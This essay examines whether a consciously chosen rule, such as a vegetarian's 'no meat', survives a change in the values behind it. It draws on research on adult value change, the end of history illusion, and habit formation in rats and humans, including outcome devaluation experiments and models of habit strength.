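# Whether a consciously chosen rule survives a change in the values behind it

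## The question and the terms it needs

People adopt some rules on purpose, such as eating no meat or giving away a tenth of their income. They usually do so because they care about something, but what people care about changes over the years, so a rule can outlast the concern behind it. Philosophers discuss whether an old decision still gives a person any reason to act when that happens, and psychologists study what keeps behaviour going after its motive has gone. The problem also worries members of the effective altruism movement, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers and suspect that they may give up as they get older.

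Suppose a woman called Ruth decides at 22 not to eat meat, because she cares about farm animals and does not want to pay for their suffering. By 35 she no longer cares about their suffering, though she has learned nothing new about farms and nobody has argued her out of her old view. The question is whether her rule survives this change.

This question contains three separate questions. Does the rule persist, meaning that it continues to govern what Ruth does? Does it bind her, meaning that it gives her a reason to comply, whether or not she does? Should Ruth at 22 have wanted it to do either?

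A rule can persist without binding, or the reverse. Ruth at 35 might order the lentils every Tuesday out of routine, with no more reason to do so than anyone else in the restaurant. Or her decision at 22 might still give her some reason to abstain, but she eats the steak anyway. In that case the rule still binds her but has stopped persisting. So an experiment on routine may explain why Ruth orders the lentils, but it cannot show that ordering the chicken would be a mistake.

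What she should have wanted at 22 is a separate question. She might have wanted something to hold her to the rule, like the young Russian nobleman in Derek Parfit's thought experiment, who limits what his older self can do. Or she might have thought that she would know more at 35, and preferred to leave her older self free to decide.

A chosen rule is a general instruction for one's own conduct that a person consciously adopts for a reason. Someone whose parents never served meat, and who never thought about it, has no chosen rule. Many chosen rules are heuristics, meaning that they stand in for case-by-case judgement. Ruth objects to paying for cruelty, and in principle she could work out for each dish who supplied the meat, how the animals lived and whether her order will affect what the restaurant buys next. But she can't find any of this out while ordering, and her desire for the steak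 could sway her judgement. "No meat" takes less thought and leaves less room for excuses. It also forbids some harmless meals, such as the half of a friend's steak that is about to be thrown away.

"Policy" is the philosopher Michael Bratman's term for a general intention to act in a certain way whenever a certain kind of situation arises. Ruth has a policy as long as she intends to go on abstaining. A habit is a learned link that lets a situation trigger a response without the person consulting any goal. Ruth may well have both at 30, and an onlooker could not tell which one kept her from buying meat until she no longer had the goal.

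### Four changes that look alike

Suppose a friend sees Ruth eating a burger at 35. Her values may have changed, as in the case already described. This is value drift, a change over time in what a person cares about. But at least three other things could explain why she is eating it.

Ruth may care as much as ever but have changed her mind about the facts. Perhaps she now believes that one shopper's abstention makes no difference to how many animals a farm raises. She can then decide what to do by returning to the reason for the rule. She can drop the rule if the new belief is true, because the rule then does nothing for animals, but she should take it up again if the belief is false. Ruth at 22 would have agreed, given the same information.

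Or her circumstances have changed. She has married a man who cooks meat, they have two small children, and dinner has to be on the table in half an hour. She still cares about the animals, but avoiding meat is now harder. She needs practical solutions, such as easier recipes, a deal with her husband, or perhaps an exception for his mother's Sunday lunch. She has to weigh the animals against the trouble, and she can because she still cares about both.

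The remaining possibility is that Ruth is tempted. She cares, and will care tomorrow, but tonight she wants the barbecue because it smells good. People adopt rules partly for such moments, and the sensible response is to keep to the rule until the wish passes.

None of these answers helps if Ruth's values have changed. More information will not help, because no fact is in dispute, and neither will easier vegetarian cooking, because difficulty was not the problem. If she waits until morning, she will feel no regret. Whatever keeps her off meat at 35, or gives her a reason to stay off it, has to be something other than concern for animals.

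In practice, the four overlap. If Ruth makes exceptions for her husband's family, she may find after a year that she minds less, and a change of circumstances has then become a change of values. Someone who badly wants a burger also has a motive to believe that she has outgrown her old concern. Behaviour alone rarely shows which change took place. Counts of donors who stopped giving, for instance, don't show why they stopped.

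### The dispute over value drift

Effective altruists draw part of this distinction. They use "value drift" for a change in a person's values or motivation, and "lifestyle drift" for new circumstances that make it harder to act on values she still has. Their examples of lifestyle drift include a larger house, an expensive wedding and a move to a city without like-minded friends. Both kinds of drift worry them because most of the good a 22-year-old could do would come decades later, when she will have more money and skill, and either kind can prevent it.

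Critics inside the movement object that much apparent value drift is the same motive producing different behavior in a new situation. Suppose that Ruth at 22 lived among vegetarians, wanted their respect more than she admitted, and won it by giving up meat. At 35 she wants the respect of colleagues who find vegetarians tiresome, so she eats the burger. Her strongest motive has not changed, and concern for animals mattered less than she supposed. This is surely true of some people, and it can be tested, because someone like this should give up meat again if she returns to living among vegetarians. But the objection does not show that value drift never happens, since Ruth may have had both motives at 22 and lost one of them.

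A related disagreement is about how to tell whether someone's values have changed. One person living near San Francisco reported that seeing extreme inequality every day had gradually dulled the anger it once caused, without any rethinking. A sceptic replied that the person's values were intact and only the conditions had changed, since someone whose values had changed would not be worried about it. The first speaker was unconvinced, and asked whether someone who stops acting on a concern still has it to the same extent. On either view, Ruth's values have changed, because she has lost the feeling and is not worried by its loss.

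The same sceptic also doubted that values can drift. On this account, to have a value is to be in the habit of judging certain things good. Different conditions produce different habits, and resisting the change is only attachment to the way one happens to be now. Opponents answered that every value has causes, so this argument, if it worked, would count against keeping any value. They added that people fear losing the values they would hold on reflection. A good argument that changes Ruth's mind takes nothing from her in that sense, whereas a head injury, years of propaganda or an unnoticed wish to fit in might. The opponents have the better argument, and it implies that Ruth, at 22, can welcome being persuaded and still want protection against going numb.

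There is also a complaint that people in the movement nearly always use "drift" to mean becoming less altruistic, although everyone who joined must have moved away from some earlier set of priorities. Using "value drift" neutrally, for a change in any direction and from any cause, avoids assuming that the younger self was right.

### How much adult values change

Several research teams have followed the same adults for a decade or more. They mostly use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which sorts values into about ten types, including benevolence (care for the people around you), universalism (care for everyone and for nature), power, security and stimulation.

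The data closest to Ruth's age come from the Netherlands. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) analysed the answers of 1,599 people who completed a values questionnaire seven times between 2008 and 2020. For each person, they correlated the ranking of nine values by importance at the start with the ranking at the end, so that 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. The median correlation was 0.70. In the youngest group, which had only 106 members and an average age of 21 at the start, the median was 0.51, and a quarter of the group scored below 0.3.

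Some of this movement is noise, because people do not answer a questionnaire the same way twice. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, cite an average correlation of 0.75 between two tests six weeks apart. Leijen and colleagues compared where people in the Dutch panel stood relative to one another on each value, and found an average correlation of 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after twelve. If hardly anyone's values change within a year, 0.53 is about the highest correlation the questionnaire can produce, and the corrected figure for twelve years is 0.44 divided by 0.53, or roughly 0.83. This crude correction suggests that most adults' values change slowly. Smallenbroek and Stanciu studied 10,860 members of the same panel, aged 25 to 70, and found more change among the younger ones.

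Average shifts are small too. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) followed 242 German peace activists and sympathisers from an average age of 28 to 46. On a scale from 0 to 8, the average importance they gave to helpfulness and environmental protection rose from 6.19 to 6.41, while the importance they gave to order, politeness and tradition rose by about half a point. In a representative German sample, the researchers found that all the broad groups of values kept changing up to about age 40.

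Ruth's change is therefore the opposite of the average one. In the youngest Dutch group, benevolence and universalism became more important over the twelve years. But some people's scores can fall even when the average rises. The questionnaires also covered abstractions such as equality or being helpful, not farm animals, so a person could keep a high score on universalism while losing interest in pigs.

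### Whether people expect it

What Ruth should have wanted from her rule at 22 depends partly on whether she could foresee this. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) is the best-known evidence that people do not, and reports surveys of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In the study on values, 2,717 adults rated how important ten values were to them now. Some then rated them as they would have ten years earlier, and the others as they expected to in ten years. The researchers compared, for example, the change 22-year-olds expected by 32 with the change 32-year-olds remembered since 22. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older reported. The gap narrowed with age but was still present among people over fifty.

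That study did not follow anyone over time, so the gap between remembered and predicted change could come from errors in memory as easily as from errors in prediction. For personality, the team checked this against a separate survey that had tested 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where a higher number means less change, the actual figure was 0.52, the remembered figure 0.51 and the predicted figure 0.65. The team had no such check for values, as Jarrett (2013) pointed out in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*.

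The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg found a deeper fault, and *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) gives a simple example. Someone who scores 50 out of 100 on extraversion expects to move 15 points in the next decade but has no idea in which direction. Her best guess at her future score is halfway between 35 and 65, which is 50, so she appears to predict no change. In general, if D is the change in her score, her best guess gives |E(D)|, the size of the average change, while the researchers want E(|D|), the average size of the change. The first can never be larger than the second, so even perfect forecasters may seem to underestimate how much they will change. Readers of Ellenberg's blog reanalysed the data sets that allowed it, and most of the effect disappeared.

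Quoidbach and colleagues partly foresaw this difficulty. They asked another 1,163 people only how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person", and predicted change was again smaller than reported change. That question does not depend on the direction of change, but it is not specifically about values. Their study of preferences has a form of the same problem. Participants said whether their best friend, favourite music and three other favourites would be the same in ten years. Someone who gives each a 40 per cent chance of changing is most likely to be right about each by answering "the same", even though they expect two of the five to change on average.

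Life satisfaction is not a value, but it allows a fairer test because real follow-up data exist. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, compared what 2,390 Americans had predicted on a scale from 0 to 10 with what they reported about nine years later. They found that 36 per cent had expected too little change, 38 per cent were right and 26 per cent had expected too much. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed the survey and found that people underestimated the size of the change on average. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, also found this when they ignored the direction of change, with 0.82 points predicted and 0.97 experienced. When they took direction into account, they found that people had expected too much improvement.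 Ellenberg's objection also applies to the gap between 0.82 and 0.97, since a gap of that kind would appear even if everyone forecast perfectly.

People seem to underestimate how much personality changes. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime, and the respondents placed personality traits near the bottom. In eight long-running surveys, however, traits changed about as much as life satisfaction, income and self-esteem, and often more. People may plausibly underestimate future change in their own values too, but this is still unproven, because the respondents were judging traits, and in people in general. The Dutch figures are more useful to Ruth, who is 22, because they give someone her age good reason to allow for a different order of priorities by her mid-thirties.

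## How a repeated rule becomes a habit that no longer consults its goal

If Ruth still orders the lentils at age 35, it may be only because she has ordered them several hundred times before. Habit could keep her following her rule even if she no longer cared about animals or remembered choosing the rule.

### From goal to trigger

Habits usually begin with a goal. Wood and Neal (2007), in *A New Look at Habits and the Habit–Goal Interface*, give the example of a person who buys a newspaper each morning with her coffee. At first she buys it to read the news or kill time. But she always buys it in the same café, from the same barista, just after ordering, and each repetition slightly strengthens the link in her memory between these surroundings and buying the paper. Eventually the sight of the barista is enough to make her reach for it without having to think about the news.

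Ruth goes through the same steps. At 22 she reads the menu in the office canteen, thinks about pigs and picks the lentils. The canteen changes little from week to week, and she keeps making the same choice because she still cares. The queue, the counter and the smell of gravy come just before that choice so often that they begin to trigger it. By 30 she picks the lentils before she has thought about pigs at all. She would not have repeated the choice through the first months without her concern for pigs, but she no longer needs that concern to make it again.

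The link between setting and action strengthens and weakens slowly. It belongs to procedural memory, which also holds skills such as riding a bicycle, and only patterns that recur many times change that memory much. According to Wood and Neal, an established habit therefore changes little when a person's wants change or when the person makes an occasional exception. They are less sure how the setting starts the action. The link may be a bare association, so that seeing the counter brings the usual action to mind and Ruth does it. Or years of satisfying lunches may have attached some of the satisfaction to the counter itself, so that seeing it makes her want to do what she usually does there.

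Repetition alone does not prove a habit. Wood and Rünger (2016), in *Psychology of Habit*, describe research in which people recorded once an hour what they were doing. About 43 per cent of their actions were things they did almost every day, usually in the same place. Many of these were probably habits, but a person may also do something every day because she wants the result each time.

### Making the result unwanted

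To tell a habit from an action still guided by its goal, an experimenter has to make the result unwanted and see whether the action continues. This is the outcome devaluation test, and the classic version uses rats.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind free. They then made some of the rats averse to the food they had worked for, and the others averse to the free food. The usual way to create an aversion is to let a rat eat the food and then inject the rat with lithium chloride, which makes it sick. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it produced no food, so the rats had to rely on memory. If food had come, a rat that now disliked it could have learned afresh that pressing was a bad idea.

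The rats that had developed an aversion to the food they had earned by pressing the lever pressed less than the others. Later checks confirmed that both groups had aversions of similar strength, so the sickness alone could not explain the difference. The rats must have connected the lever with that particular food and pressed less because they no longer wanted it, which means their pressing was goal-directed.

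Adams then compared rats that had earned 100 pellets in training with rats that had earned 500 (*Variations in the sensitivity of instrumental responding to reinforcer devaluation*, 1982). The aversion reduced pressing in the first group but not in the second. The heavily trained rats kept working for a food they would have refused, which is roughly Ruth's position at 35.

The number of repetitions is only part of the explanation. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, describes an earlier experiment by Adams in which rats also ignored the devaluation after only five sessions. In the first session, every press produced a pellet. In the other four, each half an hour long, a press produced a pellet only after an unpredictable wait that averaged one minute, so a rat could get only about 120 pellets in all four.

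*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes rats that showed no sign of habit after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, although about 360 can be enough to form one in other procedures. These rats could earn food only while a 30-second tone was playing, and about half the tones ended without any food. When Bouton's team arranged for every tone to bring at least one pellet, the rats did form a habit. Bouton proposes that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable.

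In 1985 Dickinson had instead proposed that long training produces habits mainly because it makes behaviour uniform. A well-trained rat presses at a steady rate and food arrives at a steady rate, so the rat no longer experiences any connection between how much it presses and how much food it gets.

Both explanations suggest that a rule without exceptions should turn into a habit more easily than a flexible one. Ruth never eats meat, so she never compares a week with meat to a week without. Even if she did, her meals wouldn't show her whether farm animals suffered less, which was her original goal. Someone who eats meat only at weekends has to notice the choice every Friday. But this extrapolates from experiments on rats working for food they could taste, which weren't designed to test moral rules.

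Other results fit Ruth's case less well. Rats that learn two different actions for two different foods usually stay sensitive to devaluation, however long they train. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, point out that this is odd, since people seem to form habits easily while surrounded by alternatives. They also object that experimenters infer a habit from finding no difference between two groups, when a small or noisy experiment can miss a real difference. And a rat that keeps pressing may be confused or trying things out because the food has stopped.

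Brain damage studies address part of this objection. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, learn the task almost normally but remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex are insensitive to it even after moderate training. Confusion or small samples would not easily produce both results, so there are probably two processes.

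The goal-directed process also seems to survive after a habit forms. When experimenters switch off another part of the prefrontal cortex in heavily trained rats, the rats go back to pressing only for food they want. Bouton found that a change of surroundings or an unexpected reward can also restore this goal-directed behavior, and concludes that a habit suppresses goal-directed control without erasing it. So even after years of choosing lentils automatically, Ruth could choose by what she wants today if something makes her notice the choice.

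### What a habit stores

Researchers disagree about what the brain retains when an action becomes habitual, and their answers lead to opposite predictions about Ruth. In the older model, a habit is a record of how rewarding an action used to be. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) describes two ways of judging an action. One, called tree search, is to work forward through the action's consequences: pressing the lever releases a pellet, going to the tray gets the pellet, and the pellet is good to eat. If the pellet becomes disgusting, the last step changes, and so does the calculated value of pressing the lever.

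The alternative is to keep a single number for each action in each situation, which summarises how much reward has usually followed. This is called caching. In its simplest form, the number Q changes after each performance like this:

new Q = Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward that followed, and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far one experience moves Q. Q contains no information about which reward it was, so an animal that relies on Q will keep pressing after the pellets become disgusting, until it has pressed and received them enough times to bring Q down.

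Daw and colleagues propose that the brain uses whichever estimate is less uncertain. Early in training this is tree search, because one new fact about the pellets immediately changes the estimated value of every step that leads to them, while cached values adjust one step at a time. After long training both methods have plenty of data, but each step of forward calculation adds some error, so the cached value becomes the more reliable guide to actions several steps away from the reward. In their simulations, lever pressing became a habit but going to the food tray, which is one step from the food, did not. Experiments on rats support both results, although the evidence about the tray is weaker. The simulations also explain why rats that must learn about two levers remain goal-directed. Their experience is spread over more possibilities, so the cached values stay uncertain.

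In the newer model, a habit contains no record of reward at all. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, assign both tree search and caching to the goal-directed side, since both estimate how good an action is. Habit is then only a tendency to repeat what one has usually done in a situation, whatever came of it. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig give the equations in *Habits without Values* (2019). For each action in a given situation there is a habit strength H, which changes on each occasion like this:

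new H = H + α(a − H)

Here a is 1 if the person took the action and 0 if she did something else. Its value doesn't depend on why she acted, so a choice made from conviction strengthens the habit as much as one made from routine. Her behaviour depends on a weighted combination of habit strengths and goal-directed values, and the weight shifts towards habit as habits become stronger.

Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation. Action A was rewarded half the time and action B never, until the two swapped after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed part of the model soon favoured B. The habit strengths favoured A for much longer, and shifted only once the simulated agent was consistently choosing B. Meanwhile, the weight shifted back towards goal-directed control, because habit now made the agent miss rewards.

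The two formulas are the same except that one contains the reward and the other contains the action. Suppose Ruth used to get a little satisfaction from ordering the lentils, and no longer does. The models then predict different effects of her next few dozen lunches on the habit.

| | Daw and colleagues | Miller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the habit stores | How rewarding the action has been | How regularly she has taken the action |
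| If she keeps ordering lentils without the glow | The habit weakens | The habit stays strong or grows |
| If she starts ordering meat | The value stored for lentils stays roughly as it was | The lentil habit weakens |

On the older model, then, following the rule without believing in it gradually wears the habit out, whereas on the newer model it maintains the habit. But the glow may not have been Ruth's only reward. If she also likes the taste of the lentils or enjoys a quick lunch, the habit could last on the older model too.

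Adams's early experiment shows why the devaluation test cannot decide between the two models. While no pellets came, his rats pressed as if they had no aversion to the pellets. When pressing produced pellets again, they pressed less than rats without the aversion. Both models allow for this, since the cached value would fall in one and the goal-directed process would take over in the other.

Watson and colleagues wrote in their review that nobody had tested the newer model directly. More direct evidence now supports it. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) looked for the quantity a − H in the brains of mice. The mice heard a burst of tones and had to go left or right depending on whether the tones were mostly low or high. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine release followed the difference between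 what a mouse did and what it usually did after that sound. The signal shrank as the mice learned the task and grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced a familiar one, but it did not change with the size of the reward. When the researchers triggered extra dopamine there at the moment of choice, the mice became more likely over the session to repeat that choice.

The same study explains why a habit needs a goal to get started. In a computer model of the task, a system that learned only from repetition never improved, because it started by choosing at random and then repeated those choices. It could take over only after a reward-based system was regularly making the right choice. The mice showed the same pattern. Switching off the tail of the striatum did not affect their choices early in training, but it had a growing effect once they were choosing correctly more than about 65 per cent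 of the time.

There is some evidence from people too. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) had volunteers make some choices more often than others over several days of training, and varied the frequency of a choice separately from its reward. More frequent choices led to stronger habits. But the team also compared six laboratory measures of habit and found no sign that they measured the same thing or predicted the habits people reported in daily life. It seems likely that repetition alone can build a habit, but it is much less certain how much of an ordinary person's routine forms this way.

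### Fifty lunches

Suppose the newer model is right and α is 0.05, so that each lunch closes one twentieth of the gap between H and its limit of 1. Ruth starts at 22 with no habit, so H is 0. After n lunches of lentils in a row, H is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.40 after ten lunches, 0.64 after twenty and 0.92 after fifty. Further repetition adds little because H is already close to its limit.

Suppose that at 35, when H is practically 1, she stops caring and orders meat every time. Each lunch multiplies H by 0.95, so H falls to 0.49 after 14 lunches and 0.08 after 50. A habit that took ten weeks of working days to build is practically gone after another ten. The thirteen years of lentils in between make almost no difference, because H was already close to its limit after the first few months.

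These losses occur only when she is in the canteen and does something else, so in the formula a year off work leaves H unchanged. Real memories presumably fade somewhat, but associations of this kind can be very durable. Greenstreet and colleagues cite work on the corresponding brain region in primates in which learned responses lasted more than 100 days without reward.

So a habit outlives its goal only while something keeps producing the action, and that something can be the habit itself. Suppose Ruth's liking for steak pulls her towards ordering it with a strength of 0.6 on the same scale, habit and desire have equal weight, and she always follows the stronger pull. With H almost at 1, she orders the lentils, which keeps H where it is, so she will order them again tomorrow. Her rule could continue this way for years after her concern has gone.

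But then her doctor tells her to eat red meat for two weeks because she is short of iron. After ten of these lunches H is 0.599, just below the pull of the steak. She goes on ordering meat afterwards, and every steak weakens the old habit further. In reality she would also be acquiring a habit of ordering meat, so the change might take fewer than ten lunches. If she liked steak so much that its pull was 1.2, which is more than H can reach, she would have abandoned the lentils on the first day after she stopped caring. If she had no taste for steak at all, she might have returned to the lentils after the treatment.

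The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Habit can keep someone following a rule after she stops caring about its goal, if she has no strong desire to break it. It is much less likely to do so if she has wanted a steak for thirteen years and held back for the sake of the animals. And since she no longer has that concern as a reason to resume the rule after an interruption, a break that would once have been temporary can become permanent.

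### How long a habit takes to form

A learning rate of 0.05 gives a timescale close to what people report. Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*, asked 96 volunteers to choose something to eat, drink or do once a day after a fixed cue, such as breakfast. For twelve weeks they rated how automatic it felt. Among the 39 people whose ratings followed a smooth curve, the median time to come within 5 per cent of its plateau was 66 days. The model above, with α at 0.05, takes 59 repetitions to get that close.

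Individual times ranged from 18 to 254 days, which corresponds to learning rates from about 0.15 down to 0.01. The longest times are projections, since the study lasted only 84 days. Missing a single day made little difference, which is consistent with the formula, where one omission lowers H from 0.92 to 0.88.

Later research confirms that there is no standard time for a habit to form. Singh, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Form a Habit*, reviewed 20 studies of health habits and found medians of 59 to 66 days but averages of 106 to 154, because some people take much longer than others. Buyalskaya, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?*, used records of gym visits and of hand-washing by hospital staff instead of people's own ratings. They treated a habit as formed when a person's behaviour became predictable from the circumstances,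 which took weeks for hand-washing and months for going to the gym. Hospital workers have many occasions to wash their hands in a shift, so the difference may be smaller if measured in repetitions instead of days.

These studies don't show how long Ruth must keep her rule before it could survive a change in her values. The volunteers rated how automatic an action felt while they still wanted its benefits, and a predictable gym-goer may just still want to be fit. An action can feel automatic long before it would continue without its goal, and experiments that remove the goal in people have had mixed results. Two months is therefore better read as a minimum for a daily action than as the time after which a rule would survive without its goal.

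### Which rules can become habits

A rule can become a habit only if it often leads to much the same action in much the same setting. Wood and Rünger stress that a habit attaches to a specific response. A strong and lasting goal does not create a habit if the person pursues it in a different way each time.

"No meat" meets these conditions better than its wording suggests. The rule names only something to avoid, and a habit needs something to do, but Ruth keeps the rule by doing a few things: she takes the lentils in the canteen, walks past the butcher's counter in the supermarket and makes bean chilli on Thursdays. Each has a stable cue and comes round every few days.

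So Ruth has several habits, each tied to a setting, rather than a single habit of not eating meat, and she can lose one without losing the others. Wood and Neal describe a study of students who moved to a new university. Their everyday habits broke down when the move changed the particular circumstances in which they used to act, and changes in what they wanted did not explain this. If Ruth changes jobs at 35, then, she will lose the canteen habit. She might eat burgers with her new colleagues and still make bean chilli at home. An onlooker might take this for hypocrisy or a compromise, though she had decided on neither. A wedding in another country, with an unfamiliar menu, would trigger none of her habits.

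Some of these habits may last because they have become part of a larger routine. Watson and colleagues describe a theory in which a goal sets off a whole sequence of actions, and the person does not evaluate each step. That is how someone who sets out for the dry cleaner's can end up driving to work. Ruth does the weekly shopping to fill the fridge, and she still has that goal at 35, so she follows her usual route round the supermarket, which misses the butcher's counter.

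Rules about giving money become habits less easily. If Ruth pays a tenth of her income to charity once a year, H reaches only 0.40 after ten years in the example above. If she paid monthly by hand, she would reach fifty repetitions in just over four years. With a standing order, the bank makes the payments for her, so she doesn't develop a habit of giving.

"Give to the best charity" can hardly become a habit. The best charity may change from year to year, and the only way to find it is to compare how much good charities do. Ruth would have to consult the goal every time she applied the rule, so if she stopped caring about the goal, there would be no fixed action for December to trigger. She might drift into giving to the same charity every year, and that could become a habit. But it is a different rule, and by following it she could keep giving to a charity long after it stopped being the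 best.

Cushman and Morris (2015) argue in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* that people can choose the goal itself by habit and then plan flexibly how to reach it. Planning for every possible goal would take too long, so people choose goals whose pursuit has been rewarded before. Cushman and Morris built a formal model of this process and found that people used the process without instruction in an experiment with a series of linked choices.

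This widens the range of rules that habit can support. At the foreign wedding, opening the menu might be enough to set Ruth looking for a dish without meat, even though she has never seen any of the dishes. Similarly, a donor might sit down every December, out of habit, to work out where her money would do the most good. But she would still have to spend an evening comparing charities, and if she no longer cared which of them did more good, she would have little reason to finish.

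## How far human habits outlast a change in what people want

The experiments on rats suggest that Ruth could keep ordering lentils long after she stopped caring about animals. This is harder to show in people, because an experimenter cannot easily take away someone's reason for acting. The best-known attempt tried to do so by giving people stale popcorn.

### The popcorn experiments

Ninety-eight people who had come to see a film at a campus cinema agreed to rate some trailers first, for six dollars. Each got a bottle of water and a box of popcorn that was either an hour or a week old. They sat well apart, watched trailers for fifteen minutes and handed back their boxes, which the researchers weighed. The researchers waited until then to ask how much they had liked the popcorn and how often they ate popcorn at the cinema. Another 60 people did the same in a meeting room nearby, with music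 videos instead of trailers. The boxes and the lighting matched those in the cinema, but nobody was used to eating popcorn there.

In the cinema, people with a strong popcorn habit ate about 63 per cent of the box whether the popcorn was fresh or stale. They disliked the stale popcorn as much as everyone else did, but people with a weak habit left far more of it. In the meeting room, even people with a strong habit ate much less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh.

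A second experiment, with 89 people, took place entirely in the cinema. Each box had a handle, and participants had to keep one hand through it and eat with the other. Among those who could eat with their usual hand, only people with a weak habit ate less when the popcorn was stale. But when people with a strong habit had to use their other hand, they too ate less of the stale popcorn. The researchers attribute this to the clumsy hand interrupting a normally automatic movement, which allowed people's dislike of the popcorn to affect how much they ate. They also tested everyone's memory for details of the trailers and found no sign that using the unusual hand had made people pay more attention to the food.

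The table shows how much less people ate from a stale box than from a fresh one, in percentage points of the box.

| Popcorn habit | First experiment, cinema | First experiment, meeting room | Second experiment, usual hand | Second experiment, other hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30 | 11 | 12 | 0 |
| Moderate | 20 | 17 | 1 | 6 |
| Strong | 10 | 23 | −9 | 13 |

The −9 means that people with a strong habit ate more stale popcorn than fresh, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The 0 is probably because people with a weak habit ate so little fresh popcorn with the wrong hand that they could hardly eat less of the stale.

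Two of the researchers and a colleague later counted these results among the clearest evidence that habits and goals control behaviour separately (Wood et al., 2021, *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*). But the crucial figure, the 10 in the first column, is not very precise. Because it was not statistically significant, the researchers concluded that people with a strong habit ate the same amount either way. Its standard error was about 7 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 23 points less of the stale popcorn to 4 points more. When the researchers allowed for how much each person had liked the popcorn, the overall pattern was not statistically significant in either experiment.

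The study also measured habit strength with a single question, answered on a seven-point scale, about how often the person ate popcorn at the cinema, and frequency alone does not prove a habit.

The popcorn didn't change people's motives much either. Average liking in the first experiment was 3.6 out of 7 for fresh popcorn and 2.7 for stale, so even the fresh popcorn was not very good. Only the taste of a free snack changed, for a quarter of an hour in the dark. Nobody stopped caring about anything that had mattered to them for years, and nobody had to order the popcorn, whereas Ruth has to order her lentils.

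Wood et al. describe an experiment that comes closer to a change of conviction. Some participants did a tiring task, and then everyone received a message about the health risks of sugar. The tired participants found the message more persuasive, but when they later tasted some drinks, those who were used to sugary drinks kept drinking them despite their new opinion. Participants who were not tired avoided the sugary drinks, even if they had a strong habit. So habit prevailed over a new conviction, but only in people who were too tired to act on that conviction, and only for the length of one experiment.

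### Attempts to build a habit in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid relying on people's reports of their habits by training a new habit, as with the rats, and deciding at random who gets more practice. In 2009 the psychologist Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues seemed to have created a habit this way. Their volunteers learned to press keys for two snacks when certain images appeared on a screen. Sixteen people trained for one day and fifteen for three. Each then ate one of the snacks until it lost its appeal and went back to the keys, which no longer produced any food. Those trained for one day pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, while those trained for three days kept pressing for it, as Adams's heavily trained rats had done.

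Other researchers could not repeat this. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments, two of which followed Tricomi's procedure. In another, a white shape on the left or right of a screen warned volunteers of an electric shock to the wrist on that side, which they could prevent by pressing a pedal with the foot on the same side. Some practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the volunteer that no more shocks would come there. Anyone who had formed a habit should have kept pressing the pedal for that wrist. Volunteers with more practice were no more likely to do this, and extra practice made no difference in the other four experiments either.

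Tricomi then joined a larger attempt in four laboratories. Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the effects of training duration*, trained 306 people for either one day or three and found no effect of the extra days in any laboratory. On average, people in both groups pressed less for the snack they had eaten too much of, but only 94 people changed their behaviour a great deal, and the other 212 hardly changed it. The researchers suggested that most people had already formed the habit on the first day, so two more days could add little.

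A simpler explanation for the 212 is that they still wanted the snack. Someone who is full of crisps may still be glad of some to take home, and she knows she won't have to eat them on the spot. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the snacks with money in *The evaluation of devaluation*. After training 107 students for one day or three, they announced that one of the two outcomes would now cost money instead of earning it. This time only 36 people fell into the group that changed less, and most of them still cut down somewhat. If anything, extra training made people more flexible. Of the 52 who trained for three days, 40 adapted well, compared with 31 of the 55 who trained for one.

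The students who changed least also tended to rate the losing outcome as less unpleasant, and some had apparently misunderstood the instructions. When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the data from the four laboratories, they also found that people who still liked the snack more had changed their behaviour less. The correlations were modest (0.32 for the students and 0.20 for the earlier data), so leftover desire need not explain every case, but it probably explains many. Similarly, if Ruth says at 35 that she no longer cares about animals but avoids meat, she may still care a little.

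Another way to test for a habit is to deliver the reward just as often when the person does nothing, so the action becomes pointless while its reward stays attractive. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports that this test did not detect habits either, after three days of training.

Perhaps the training was too short. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* points out that everyday habits form slowly, in familiar places and with days between repetitions, whereas volunteers do their practice in a few long sessions in an unfamiliar room. This weakens any comparison with Ruth's thirteen years of lunches. But longer training alone may not be enough, because the paper on the degraded contingency test cites earlier work in which several weeks of training produced hardly more habitual behaviour than a few days did.

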